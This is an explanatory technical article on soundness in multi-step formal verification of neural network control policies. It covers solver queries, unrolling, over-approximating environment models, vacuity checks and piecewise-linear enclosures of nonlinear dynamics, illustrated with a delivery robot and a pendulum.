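# Sound environment models in multi-step verification of neural network policies

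## Policies, environments and queries over several steps

Engineers use trained neural networks to steer vehicles, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and set how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Such a network is a policy, which is a function that maps an observation to an action. Formally verifying a policy means trying to prove that it never causes a specified bad outcome in any of the infinitely many situations covered. Testing cannot prove this because each test covers only one situation. When a bad outcome takes several actions to develop, the proof must also cover how the world responds to each action, so the verifier needs a model of the environment in addition to the neural network. The environment is everything outside the policy that determines its next observation, including physics, sensors, communication networks and other agents. Roughly, an environment model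 is sound if it includes everything that can really happen.

Many questions about policies need no environment model. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of checking whether a robot's policy ever chooses "forward" for any sensor reading close to that of an obstacle directly ahead. This is a step-wise question about a single decision, and an ordinary neural network verifier can answer it. Multi-step verification concerns whole trajectories, so it must analyze the policy and the environment together. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy that is robust at every step may still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

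### Networks as linear pieces

Most networks in this field use one nonlinear operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in earlier layers, adds a constant and applies the ReLU to the total. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0.

Once we know which neurons in a ReLU network are active, every remaining operation is a weighted sum, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and applies one linear formula in each. With n neurons, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so the number of regions is finite but can be enormous.

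A small policy will serve as a running example. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

For positive x the first term is 0 and the output is −x. For negative x the second term is 0 and the output is again −x. The network therefore computes u = −x everywhere, so its behaviour is easy to check by hand, but a solver still has to handle the two ReLUs like any others.

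### A query is a search for a violation

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, define a verification query as a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The solver searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. The user writes Q as the opposite of the desired property, so any such input violates that property. The solver either returns such an input as a counterexample (SAT, short for satisfiable) or reports that none exists (UNSAT), in which case the property holds for every input that P allows.

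Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of two inputs and four ReLUs. To check whether its output is always positive, they leave the inputs unrestricted and set Q to "the output is at most 0". The query is SAT because the input (1, 1) produces −18. The field's annual tool competition uses the same convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

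A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can confirm it by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer needs a proof that covers every case the solver considered, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of this proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Marabou, a widely used verifier, can produce such proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports certificates for 113 of 180 benchmark queries on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, with over 1.46 million final cases in total. These certificates guard against errors in the solver but not against false constraints in the query, and many of the constraints in a multi-step query describe the environment.

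### Two kinds of solver

Marabou is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula about, for example, real numbers has a solution. One component chooses among logical alternatives, such as whether a neuron is active or inactive. Another uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to check whether the linear equations and inequalities that follow from those choices have a common solution. If they don't, the solver backtracks and tries another choice. If every choice fails, it returns UNSAT.

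Splitting on all n neurons in advance would produce 2ⁿ linear problems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the method from which Marabou grew, avoids most of these by postponing the splits. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, adjusts their values to fix this, and splits only on neurons that keep needing repair. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The problem is still NP-complete, so no such method can solve every query in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

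Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP) handle the same cases by arithmetic. A MILP is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between known bounds l < 0 and h > 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write y = ReLU(z) exactly, with one extra variable a that is either 0 or 1:

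y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ h·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The second and fourth constraints force y = z when a = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when a = 0. If the bounds show that z never changes sign, the neuron needs no 0/1 variable.

A MILP solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program, and then branches on a = 0 and a = 1 where necessary. The relaxed problem can be far too loose. In the running example, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, it allows an output of 0.25 at x = 0, where the network outputs 0. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) identifies this looseness as the encoding's main weakness and a common cause of slow solving.

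Neither approach is clearly better. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three of eight queries within four hours and Reluplex finished all eight. Tjeng and colleagues then used tighter bounds on each neuron and were two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on a different task. Marabou now includes a mode that passes the whole query to Gurobi. The tool that won in 2026, α,β-CROWN, mainly computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. It still uses a MILP for some smaller networks.

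### Unrolling the loop

When a policy runs for several steps, each action changes what it observes next. A transition relation T(x, x') can describe this loop. It is a formula that is true when state x' can follow state x in one step, and it contains the policy's choice of action and the environment's response. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) point out in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the network is deterministic but the environment need not be, so one state can have many successors.

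Let I(x) be true for the allowed initial states and B(x) for the bad ones. A violation within k steps is then a solution of

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In words: the run begins in an initial state, every step is one that the system can take, and at least one state along the way is bad. The number k is the horizon. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) introduced queries of this form for learned policies in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, borrowing the method from the verification of hardware and software, where its name is bounded model checking. UNSAT rules out every violation within k steps and leaves longer runs open.

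Each transition includes a decision by the policy, and the k decisions depend on k different states. A solver's formula has no loops and no way of calling the network again, so the query must contain a separate set of variables and constraints for each decision: k copies of the network, with identical weights. This is unrolling. (Eliyahu and colleagues number their states from 1 to k, which gives k − 1 transitions, but they still use k copies, because their definition of a bad state may refer to the policy's output in the last one.)

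Eliyahu and colleagues estimate that the worst-case amount of computation grows from 2ⁿ for one decision to 2ᵗⁿ for t decisions, because each decision needs its own copy of the network. Aurora, an experimental controller for Internet traffic, has only 48 neurons, but a query with ten copies of it has 480. Short horizons can still reveal faults, and Kazak and colleagues often found counterexamples with just two states. Wu and colleagues describe a related query on a robot's navigation policy, in which the last state had to equal the first. The solutions were endless loops, and the real robot later followed some of them.

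Until recently, the standard file format for queries, VNN-LIB, assumed one network applied once. To write a query over several steps, users had to merge copies of the network into one large network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging kept solvers from sharing bounds between copies, and that the merged file was not the one that would run in deployment. Their new version lets a query declare several networks and state that they are equal.

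### Why the environment must be linear too

The solver combines the environment's constraints with the network's in one system. After choosing a case for every ReLU, it checks whether the remaining constraints have a common solution. The simplex method can do this only if the constraints are linear, which means they can multiply an unknown by a fixed number but cannot multiply two unknowns together or take the sine of an unknown angle. The method therefore cannot handle a query with even one nonlinear equation of motion, however simple the network is.

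Piecewise-linear rules avoid this problem because they only add cases. In a multi-step version of their toy example, Eliyahu and colleagues let the environment raise both inputs by up to 1/2 after a positive output and lower them by up to 1/2 otherwise. The solver splits on the sign of the output just as it splits on a ReLU. Some solvers, including dReal and Z3, accept nonlinear constraints directly, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) cites work that applies them to learned controllers. Marabou also accepts some nonlinear functions, but its MILP encoding replaces those that are not piecewise linear with looser linear constraints.

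### The running example in full

Suppose that a delivery robot follows a path two metres wide, and let x be its distance in metres from the middle, negative to the left and positive to the right. At each step the policy above chooses a correction u, and wind or uneven ground adds a sideways push w:

x' = x + 0.5u + w

The robot starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and is safe while |x| ≤ 1. The push is unknown but lies in the interval [−W, W] at every step. This interval is the disturbance set, and the solver may pick any value from it. The example is a small case of the general form used in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). In that form, the next state is the current state plus a time step multiplied by the sum of the system's own motion, the policy's action and a bounded disturbance.

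The two-step query consists of these constraints:

```
Start:          −0.5 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.5

First step:     p₀ = ReLU(−x₀),  q₀ = ReLU(x₀),  u₀ = p₀ − q₀
                −W ≤ w₀ ≤ W
                x₁ = x₀ + 0.5u₀ + w₀

Second step:    p₁ = ReLU(−x₁),  q₁ = ReLU(x₁),  u₁ = p₁ − q₁
                −W ≤ w₁ ≤ W
                x₂ = x₁ + 0.5u₁ + w₁

Bad state:      |x₀| > 1  or  |x₁| > 1  or  |x₂| > 1
```

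The user supplies W as a fixed number, while w₀ and w₁ are unknowns that the solver can set separately. An absolute value is piecewise linear, so |x₁| > 1 can be written as x₁ > 1 or x₁ < −1.

The four ReLUs have sixteen combinations, but only four matter, because p₀ and q₀ depend on the sign of the same number, as do p₁ and q₁. In all four cases u₀ = −x₀ and u₁ = −x₁, so x₁ = 0.5x₀ + w₀ and x₂ = 0.25x₀ + 0.5w₀ + w₁. The largest possible values are 0.25 + W for x₁ and 0.125 + 1.5W for x₂, and by symmetry the smallest are the negatives of these. The query is therefore UNSAT exactly when W is at most 7/12, or about 0.583.

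With W = 0.5, the robot stays within 0.875 metres of the middle for two steps. With W = 0.6, the answer is SAT. The robot starts at 0.5, and two pushes of 0.6 take it to 0.85 and then to 1.025. A bounded query does not cover steps beyond its bound. With W = 0.55, the robot is safe for two steps, reaching at most 0.95, but a third push takes it to 1.025.

### Three things to keep apart

In this example the policy never changes, and the verdict depends entirely on the number W, which is a claim about the world. Judging that claim requires distinguishing three things.

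The encoded environment is the set of constraints that the solver receives, here the equation for x' with W = 0.5. The reference model is the set of equations or the simulator that these constraints should cover. For the robot, it might be a detailed simulator in which no push exceeds 0.4 metres. The deployed system is the policy running in the real world, with its actual sensors, timing and disturbances.

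A proof that the deployed system is safe over the horizon of the query needs three premises: the system's behaviour lies within the reference model, the reference model's behaviour lies within the encoded environment, and the solver finds no violation. The second premise makes the encoded environment an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the reference model can do and possibly more. For the robot, the constraints with W = 0.5 allow every push in the simulator, and the solver returns UNSAT. But if a real gust can move the robot by 0.6 metres, the first premise is false, and the robot can leave the path in two steps even though the solver's result is correct.

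Such gaps are common in practice. Eliyahu and colleagues observe that developers train Internet traffic controllers on an emulator, which misses many details of real networks, and then expect the controllers to work on those networks. Even when a controller is trained on the live network, new traffic sources can appear and routes can change afterward.

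## What makes an environment model sound

An encoded environment is sound with respect to a reference model if it is an over-approximation of that model. To state this exactly, let R(x, x') be the transition relation of the reference model and T(x, x') the one in the query, with the same policy choosing the actions in both. The encoding is sound if, for all states x and x',

if R(x, x') is true, then T(x, x') is true.

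A sound encoding may allow behaviour that the simulator does not. The delivery robot's simulator allows pushes of up to 0.4 metres, so the encoding with W = 0.5 is sound and one with W = 0.3 is not.

When an exact transition relation is too complex to write down, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately make T too permissive.

### Why UNSAT carries over

Suppose the reference model has a violating run of k steps, x₀, x₁, …, xₖ. The run begins in an initial state, every step satisfies R, and at least one state is bad. Because the encoding is sound, every step also satisfies T. If the query's initial and bad states include all of the reference model's, then the run satisfies the query and a correct solver returns SAT. So if a correct solver returns UNSAT, the reference model has no violating run of k steps.

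The proof compares single steps, which is much easier than comparing whole runs. It assumes that a run can always continue to step k, because the query contains all k transitions. The query would not cover a run that reached a bad state before step k and then stopped.

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, express the same idea with reachable sets. The simplified system must be able to reach every state that the original system can reach. They contrast this with methods that fit a data-driven model to the equations of motion. Such a model can be close to the original and still miss states that the original can reach, so the original may have a counterexample even when the model has none.

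### The argument in full

The three premises given earlier take two things for granted: that the system starts where the query assumes, and that the query contains the right network. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The deployed system's behaviour lies within the reference model.
2. The reference model's behaviour lies within the encoded environment.
3. The query's initial states include every state in which the deployed system can start.
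4. The network in the query computes the same function as the network in the deployed system.
5. The solver is right to return UNSAT.

The deployed system therefore reaches no bad state within the horizon, provided the query's definition of "bad" covers everything the engineers want to avoid. If any premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

The running example shows what happens when the world exceeds the reference model. Suppose that the engineers believe that no push exceeds 0.4 metres and set W = 0.4. Since the policy computes u = −x, the next position is 0.5x + w, and

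|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.4

If |x| is below 0.8, then |x'| is below 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The robot starts within 0.5 metres of the middle, so its distance from the middle always stays below 0.8 metres. Its greatest possible distances after one, two and three steps are 0.65, 0.725 and 0.7625 metres. A one-step query is enough to prove the limit for all later steps, although a bounded query normally covers only the steps within its bound. The query can start from every position with |x| below 0.8 and show that |x'| is also below 0.8.

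Suppose that real gusts reach 0.6 metres. As in the earlier SAT example, two of them can push the robot off the path, and if they continue, its position approaches 1.2. Running the solver again cannot reveal the mistake in W, because W is an input that the solver doesn't check against real gusts.

The encoding can also be too narrow even when the reference model is good. For example, the simulator might allow pushes of 0.4 metres while a typing error sets W to 0.3. Limits taken from data carry a similar risk. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska analyzed Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses the quality of streamed video. Their method can infer limits on each input from the lowest and highest values in a training dataset. Some limits are physical, such as the amount of video a player can store. But a connection slower than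 any in the dataset could produce a download time outside the inferred range, and the solver would not check it.

Initial states matter in the same way. With W = 0.55, the robot is safe for two steps if it starts within 0.5 metres of the middle. If someone sets it down at 0.9 metres, two pushes can take it to 1.0 and then 1.05. Eliyahu and colleagues avoid this problem for Aurora, the Internet traffic controller, by allowing every possible input as an initial state. They reason that such a controller should work from any starting point, for example after a change of route.

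Aurora also illustrates the premise about the network. The original network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that the solver could not handle. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The new network earned similar rewards, but it may still act differently from the original in a particular state, so a proof about the new network does not cover the original.

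The deployed network can differ from the verified one even when their weights are identical. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this the implementation gap. Engineers usually convert a network to a standard file format for verification, often through an unverified manual process. The software that runs the deployed network may then merge layers or add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be correct about a network computed with exact real numbers but wrong about the same network as it runs on a computer.

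### When the solver is wrong

Verifiers are complex programs with bugs, and a false UNSAT is hard to catch because the correct answer is usually unknown. The annual competition relies on disagreement between tools to find errors. If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the organisers run the proposed counterexample to see whether it works. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples on the main benchmarks, 55 of them from one tool. The count rose to 495 when they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most one millionth. They considered this tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another.

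Comparing tools does not help if none of them finds the violation. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard search methods miss. Any tool that reports one of these cases as safe must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues also note that Marabou appeared to verify every case in one benchmark of the 2023 competition, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

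Certificates like Marabou's offer another safeguard. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, there is a weighted sum of the equations that exposes the contradiction. Take the robot with W = 0.4 and a starting position between 0 and 0.5. A violation after one step to the right needs these constraints:

0.5x₀ + w₀ − x₁ = 0,  0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.5,  −0.4 ≤ w₀ ≤ 0.4,  x₁ ≥ 1

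The left side of the equation is at most 0.25 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.35, so it can never equal 0. Because there is only one equation, the certificate is just the weight 1. The program that checks certificates must also be correct, and *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes work to prove that it is, using the theorem prover Imandra.

### Soundness, precision, completeness and realism

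A sound encoding can be useless. If T is true for every pair of states, the encoding includes every possible reference model, but it also lets the robot jump anywhere in one step, so the solver will find a violation for almost any property. An encoding is more precise the less it adds to the reference model. The table shows how soundness and precision affect the robot's two-step query when the reference model is the simulator with pushes of up to 0.4 metres.

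| W in the query | Sound for the simulator? | Solver's answer | What follows for the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | UNSAT | Nothing |
| 0.4 | Yes, with nothing added | UNSAT | Safe for two steps |
| 0.5 | Yes | UNSAT | Safe for two steps |
| 0.6 | Yes, but too loose | SAT | Nothing, because the violation needs a push above 0.4 |

Environment models often lose precision through a convenient simplification. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. Engineers often constrain the input only to lie between 0 and 1, which is sound but imprecise because it also allows meaningless values such as 0.97. Dethise and colleagues instead add a 0/1 variable for each permitted value and require exactly one of these variables to be 1. This excludes the meaningless values but gives the solver more cases to consider.

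Completeness is a property of the solver. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An incomplete solver may answer "unknown" to a query that has a definite answer. The *Marabou Tutorial* describes loose bounds on neurons as trading some completeness for speed. These terms can mislead in discussions of the environment, because they describe only how a solver answers the query it receives. Dethise and colleagues call their MILP solver "essentially sound and complete" at a numerical precision of 10⁻⁸, but this does not show that the environment model in the query is sound.

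An environment model can be sound without being realistic. The encoding with W = 0.5 lets the wind repeatedly push the robot half a metre to the left on one step and half a metre to the right on the next. Real wind may never behave like this, but the encoding is still sound as long as it includes everything real wind does. A simulator that replays recorded gusts could look far more realistic and still leave out the rare gust that pushes the robot off the path. That omission matters more for a safety proof than the inclusion of unrealistic wind.

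### Which properties carry over

The inclusion proof works for any property that every trajectory must satisfy, such as "the robot always stays on the path" or a requirement to reach a goal by a deadline. For example, if pushes in calm weather never exceed 0.1 metres, the robot comes within 0.3 metres of the middle in at most two steps from any allowed start, because it is at most 0.275 metres away after two steps. A violation would be a run that stays more than 0.3 metres away from the start through the second step. If the encoding has no such run, neither does any reference model that it covers.

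Claims that some trajectory exists do not carry over from the encoding to the reference model. With W = 0.5, the encoding lets the robot move from 0.5 to 0.75 metres in one step, but in the simulator it can get no farther than 0.65. The claim "the robot can reach 0.7 metres in one step" is therefore true of the encoding and false of the simulator. Proving such a claim requires the opposite inclusion, in which every step in the encoding is possible in the reference model. The same is true of mixed claims such as "wherever the robot ends up, there is some way for it to return to its charger".

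A SAT answer shows only that the encoding allows some trajectory, so a counterexample is spurious if the real environment cannot produce it. Eliyahu and colleagues obtained both UNSAT and SAT results for Aurora. They found no loop of up to ten states in which network conditions stay excellent and the policy never changes its sending rate, and this holds for every network their encoding covers. They also found a run in which the policy keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum, which applies to a real network only if that network can produce the same observations.

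### Vacuous proofs

Suppose one engineer caps every push at 0.5 metres and another, preparing for storms, adds a rule that every push is at least 0.6 metres. No push satisfies both rules, so the query has no solution, whatever the policy does. The solver correctly returns UNSAT, and it would do so even if the engineers labelled every position bad.

A proof is vacuous if some part of the property it proves makes no difference to the result. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying computer chips, gives the classic example of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in a system that never sends requests. To test a part, one can replace it with "true" and then with "false" and see whether the verdict changes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Kupferman and Vardi with formalising the idea in 2003 and notes that commercial tools now routinely check for it.

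One useful check for multi-step queries is to remove the bad-state condition and run the solver again. The solver then only has to find a run that the encoding allows, so the answer should be SAT. If it is UNSAT, the constraints contradict each other, and the encoding cannot include a reference model that has any runs.

This check should cover the full horizon, because a contradiction may appear only at a late step. Pensieve's input includes the number of video segments left, which falls by one at each step. If a video has four segments left and the query requires this number to stay at or above 0, a ten-step query has no solutions, even if the policy makes a bad choice at step two. However, a SAT answer does not show that the encoding is sound. If the engineers leave pushes to the left out of the model, the robot still has many possible runs, so the check passes.

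The second check removes the constraints that link one step to the next but keeps the network copies and the input ranges. If the answer changes to SAT, the proof depended on the environment model. This happens with the robot, because the solver can then place it anywhere at the second step. If the answer stays UNSAT, the property holds however the environment responds within those ranges. This result is stronger, but it didn't need unrolling and provides no evidence that the environment model is right.

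The toy query of Eliyahu and colleagues, for example, has three copies of the network, each with two inputs, here called a and b. Each input always lies between −1 and 1 and changes by at most 1/2 per step. The property is that the output always stays below 10. The first check passes because setting all six inputs to 0 satisfies the constraints.

The second check shows that the output never exceeds 9, whatever the environment does. The output equals one neuron's value minus twice another's, and neither value can be negative, so the output is at most the first value. The first value is at most 1 more than ReLU(−5a + b + 2), which cannot exceed 5 + 1 + 2 = 8.

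As a result, the answer would be UNSAT even if the environment constraints were wrong, and the constraints in the published formula are wrong. The formula links each input to the next one in the list, so it links the first input of the first copy to the second input of the same copy. It should link each input to the matching input of the next copy, two places later. As printed, it rules out a start at a = 1, b = −1, which the description allows, and does not link the last three inputs to earlier steps.

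## Enclosing nonlinear dynamics with linear pieces

The delivery robot's next position is a weighted sum of its present position, the correction and the push, so the solver can use that equation directly. Most machines have nonlinear dynamics. For example, a car's position changes by its speed times the sine or cosine of its heading, and gravity accelerates a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle. To use such equations in a query, a verifier replaces each nonlinear function with an enclosure, a pair of piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds that provably contain the function on a given region. The solver may pick any value between the bounds. The encoding is sound because these values always include the true one, and it is more precise when the bounds are closer together.

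### Splitting the equation

The method described here comes from OVERT, the tool that Sidrane and colleagues published in 2021. OVERT first breaks a complicated formula into simple ones by giving each intermediate result a name. Take their example, sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z all between 1 and 2:

```
a = x²
b = log z
c = a + y − b
f = sin c
```

The new names are auxiliary variables, which the solver treats as additional unknowns. The third line is already linear. The other three are nonlinear, but each has only one input, so OVERT has to bound curves rather than surfaces in several dimensions. It can do this for sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, hyperbolic tangents, powers and reciprocals.

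Each curve also needs an interval on which its bounds will hold. Here a lies between 1 and 4 and b between 0 and about 0.69, so c lies between about 1.31 and 6. OVERT therefore has to bound the sine only on that interval.

### Secants and tangents

A curve is convex where it bends upward, as x² does, and concave where it bends downward. A secant, the straight line joining two points on a curve, lies above a convex curve between those points, while a tangent lies below it. On a concave curve, the secant lies below and the tangent above. OVERT splits the interval wherever the curve switches between convex and concave, and applies the matching rule to each part. Missing a switch would make the result unsound. For example, the line joining the ends of the sine curve between −1 and 1 lies above the curve on the left half and below it on the right, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

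The function x² on [0, 1] shows how tight the bounds are. With one piece, the secant from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the tangent at the midpoint give

x − 0.25 ≤ v ≤ x

where v stands for x² in the query. The secant is furthest from the curve at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25 too high. With two equal pieces, the bounds are

0.5x − 0.0625 ≤ v ≤ 0.5x  for x up to 0.5

1.5x − 0.5625 ≤ v ≤ 1.5x − 0.5  for x above 0.5

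and the largest gap falls to 0.0625. A piece of width h has a gap of h²/4, so doubling the number of pieces divides the gap by four, and ten pieces bring it down to 0.0025. The same square law holds for other smooth curves, with a constant that depends on how sharply they bend.

The upper bound takes more solver work than the lower bound. Both tangents lie below x² on the whole interval, so the query can require v to be at least as large as each of them. Each secant falls below the curve outside its own piece, so the solver must determine which piece x is in before applying the upper bound. This adds a case, as a ReLU does.

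OVERT places the breakpoints between pieces so as to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For secants above a convex function f, this leads to the condition

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

The slope of the curve at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line joining its two neighbours. For x², this gives equally spaced breakpoints. For x³ on [0, 1] with two pieces, the interior breakpoint is at about 0.577, because the curve bends more sharply toward the right and a narrower piece fits better there. Sidrane and colleagues prove that the best place for a single tangent on a fixed piece is the midpoint.

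A numerical routine finds the breakpoints. Its errors do not affect soundness, because a secant between any two points of a convex curve is still a valid upper bound, only a looser one. Rounding errors in the lines themselves, however, could push a bound slightly across the curve, so OVERT moves every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small margin.

### The pendulum

Sidrane and colleagues use an inverted pendulum, which a motor tries to keep upright, as their main example. Let θ be its angle from upright, ω its angular velocity and u the torque that the policy chooses. With the mass, length and gravity from their experiments, and a time step of 0.1, the equations are

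θ' = θ + 0.1ω

ω' = ω + 0.2 sin θ + 0.8u

(These equations already approximate continuous motion by steps, which is a separate source of error.) The first equation is linear. In the second, OVERT replaces sin θ with an auxiliary variable v and requires v to lie between two piecewise-linear bounds. With two pieces on each side of zero and a margin of 0.01, the bounds join these points:

| Bound on sin θ | Corner points (θ, v) |
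|---|---|
| Lower | (−1.571, −1.01), (−1, −1.01), (0, −0.01), (0.881, 0.761), (1.571, 0.99) |
| Upper | (−1.571, −0.99), (−0.881, −0.761), (0, 0.01), (1, 1.01), (1.571, 1.01) |

For positive angles the sine is concave, so tangents form the upper bound. The tangent at 0 and the flat tangent at the peak cross at θ = 1. Secants form the lower bound, with a breakpoint at θ = 0.881, where the slope of the sine equals the slope of the line from the origin to the peak. For negative angles the sine is convex, so tangents form the lower bound and secants form the upper bound.

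To turn corner points into a formula, OVERT uses "hat" functions. Each hat equals 1 at its own corner and falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring corners. The bound is the sum of all the hats, each multiplied by the height of its corner. In the lower bound, for example, the corner at 0.881 contributes

0.761 · max(0, min(1.135θ, −1.449(θ − 1.571)))

Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), a verifier for ReLU networks can treat every max and min as one more neuron. The pendulum's two bounds contain sixteen of them per time step, compared with 50 neurons in the smaller of the two policies tested. (The published formula for the upper bound has a reversed sign in one term and −1.00 where the margin would give −0.99. It still lies above the sine, but it loses the margin at two corners.)

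At θ = 0.5 the true sine is 0.479, and the solver may assign v any value from about 0.428 to 0.510. Multiplying this range by 0.2 leaves the next angular velocity uncertain by about 0.016. The bounds are furthest apart at θ = 1, where v can range from 0.80 to 1.01.

In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough linear pieces to keep the relative error below 2%. The extra pieces did not immediately make the problems harder to solve, because solving time depended much more on the network's 0/1 variables than on those of the dynamics. Sidrane and colleagues also gave the exact nonlinear equations to the SMT solver dReal. On a 25-step pendulum query, dReal had not finished after 12 hours, while OVERT proved the property in 77 seconds. On TORA, a cart moved by a rotating weight, dReal took three and a half hours and OVERT took 79 seconds.

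### Products of two variables

A product xy is a surface, so secants and tangents do not apply to it directly. OVERT turns it into curves with the identity

xy = exp(log x + log y)

which holds only when x and y are positive. OVERT therefore first shifts and rescales each variable to run from ξ to 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. If s and t are the rescaled variables, then x = a + ps and y = c + qt for suitable constants, and

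xy = ac + cps + aqt + pqst

The only nonlinear term left is st, whose factors are both positive, so it can be written as exp(log s + log t). This works for any ranges, but it needs three successive enclosures, and the errors in the two logarithms carry over into the exponential. The logarithm is also very steep near zero. With ξ = 0.01, it falls by about 4.6 over the range, and half of that drop lies below 0.1, so the breakpoints must be closer together there.

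McCormick bounds, which date from 1976, avoid logarithms. Suppose that x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Then x − a and y − c are both at least 0, so their product is too, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound on xy. The other combinations of limits give three more bounds. Writing z for the product:

```
z ≥ cx + ay − ac        z ≥ dx + by − bd
z ≤ dx + ay − ad        z ≤ cx + by − bc
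```

On the unit square, these bounds reduce to the form given in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015): z ≥ 0, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≤ x and z ≤ y. At the centre, the product is 0.25 but z can be anything from 0 to 0.5, a gap of 0.25 in each direction. No other point has a larger gap, because the largest errors lie where the two upper planes or the two lower planes meet, as *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) shows. On a general box, the largest gap is (b − a)(d − c)/4, so halving both ranges divides it by four.

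The four inequalities need no 0/1 variables. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes that they are the tightest convex relaxation of a product on a box. They become exact if either factor's range shrinks to a single value. To reduce the gap, a verifier has to split the box and handle each part separately. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes α,β-CROWN as working this way, starting from one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on the product.

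Another route is to write the product as a difference of squares:

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

When a product is written as a difference of two squares, each square has one input, so secants and tangents can bound it. *When MILP Beats QP* (2026) compares this method with dividing the product's surface directly into linear pieces. At a resolution of n = 5, the divided surface has 100 triangular pieces, or 60 pieces if some pairs of triangles are merged into square ones, while the difference of squares needs two functions of ten pieces each. Both versions approximate the product but do not enclose it, so a verifier would have to add their maximum error as a margin.

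Bounding every product separately can give loose bounds when an equation contains many products, because it allows them all to take their worst values at once, even where no single choice of the variables could do that. Boland and colleagues compared the gap left by McCormick's inequalities with the smallest gap that any convex relaxation of the whole sum could achieve. For random sums of products in n variables, the McCormick gap is almost always at least √n/4 times the smallest gap when n is large.

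### Polyhedral enclosures

The car in a standard benchmark has a heading x₃ and a speed x₄, and its position changes in proportion to x₄ cos x₃ in one direction and x₄ sin x₃ in the other. OVERT splits each of these products into a cosine or sine, two logarithms and an exponential. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) instead introduces OvertPoly, a tool that bounds each product as one surface over heading and speed.

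OvertPoly lays a grid over the two variables and gives every grid point a lower and an upper value. For cos x₃, these values come from OVERT's one-dimensional bounds, and for x₄, both equal the speed itself. It then extends both sets of values to a common grid, interpolating where points are missing. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the extended bounds remain valid.

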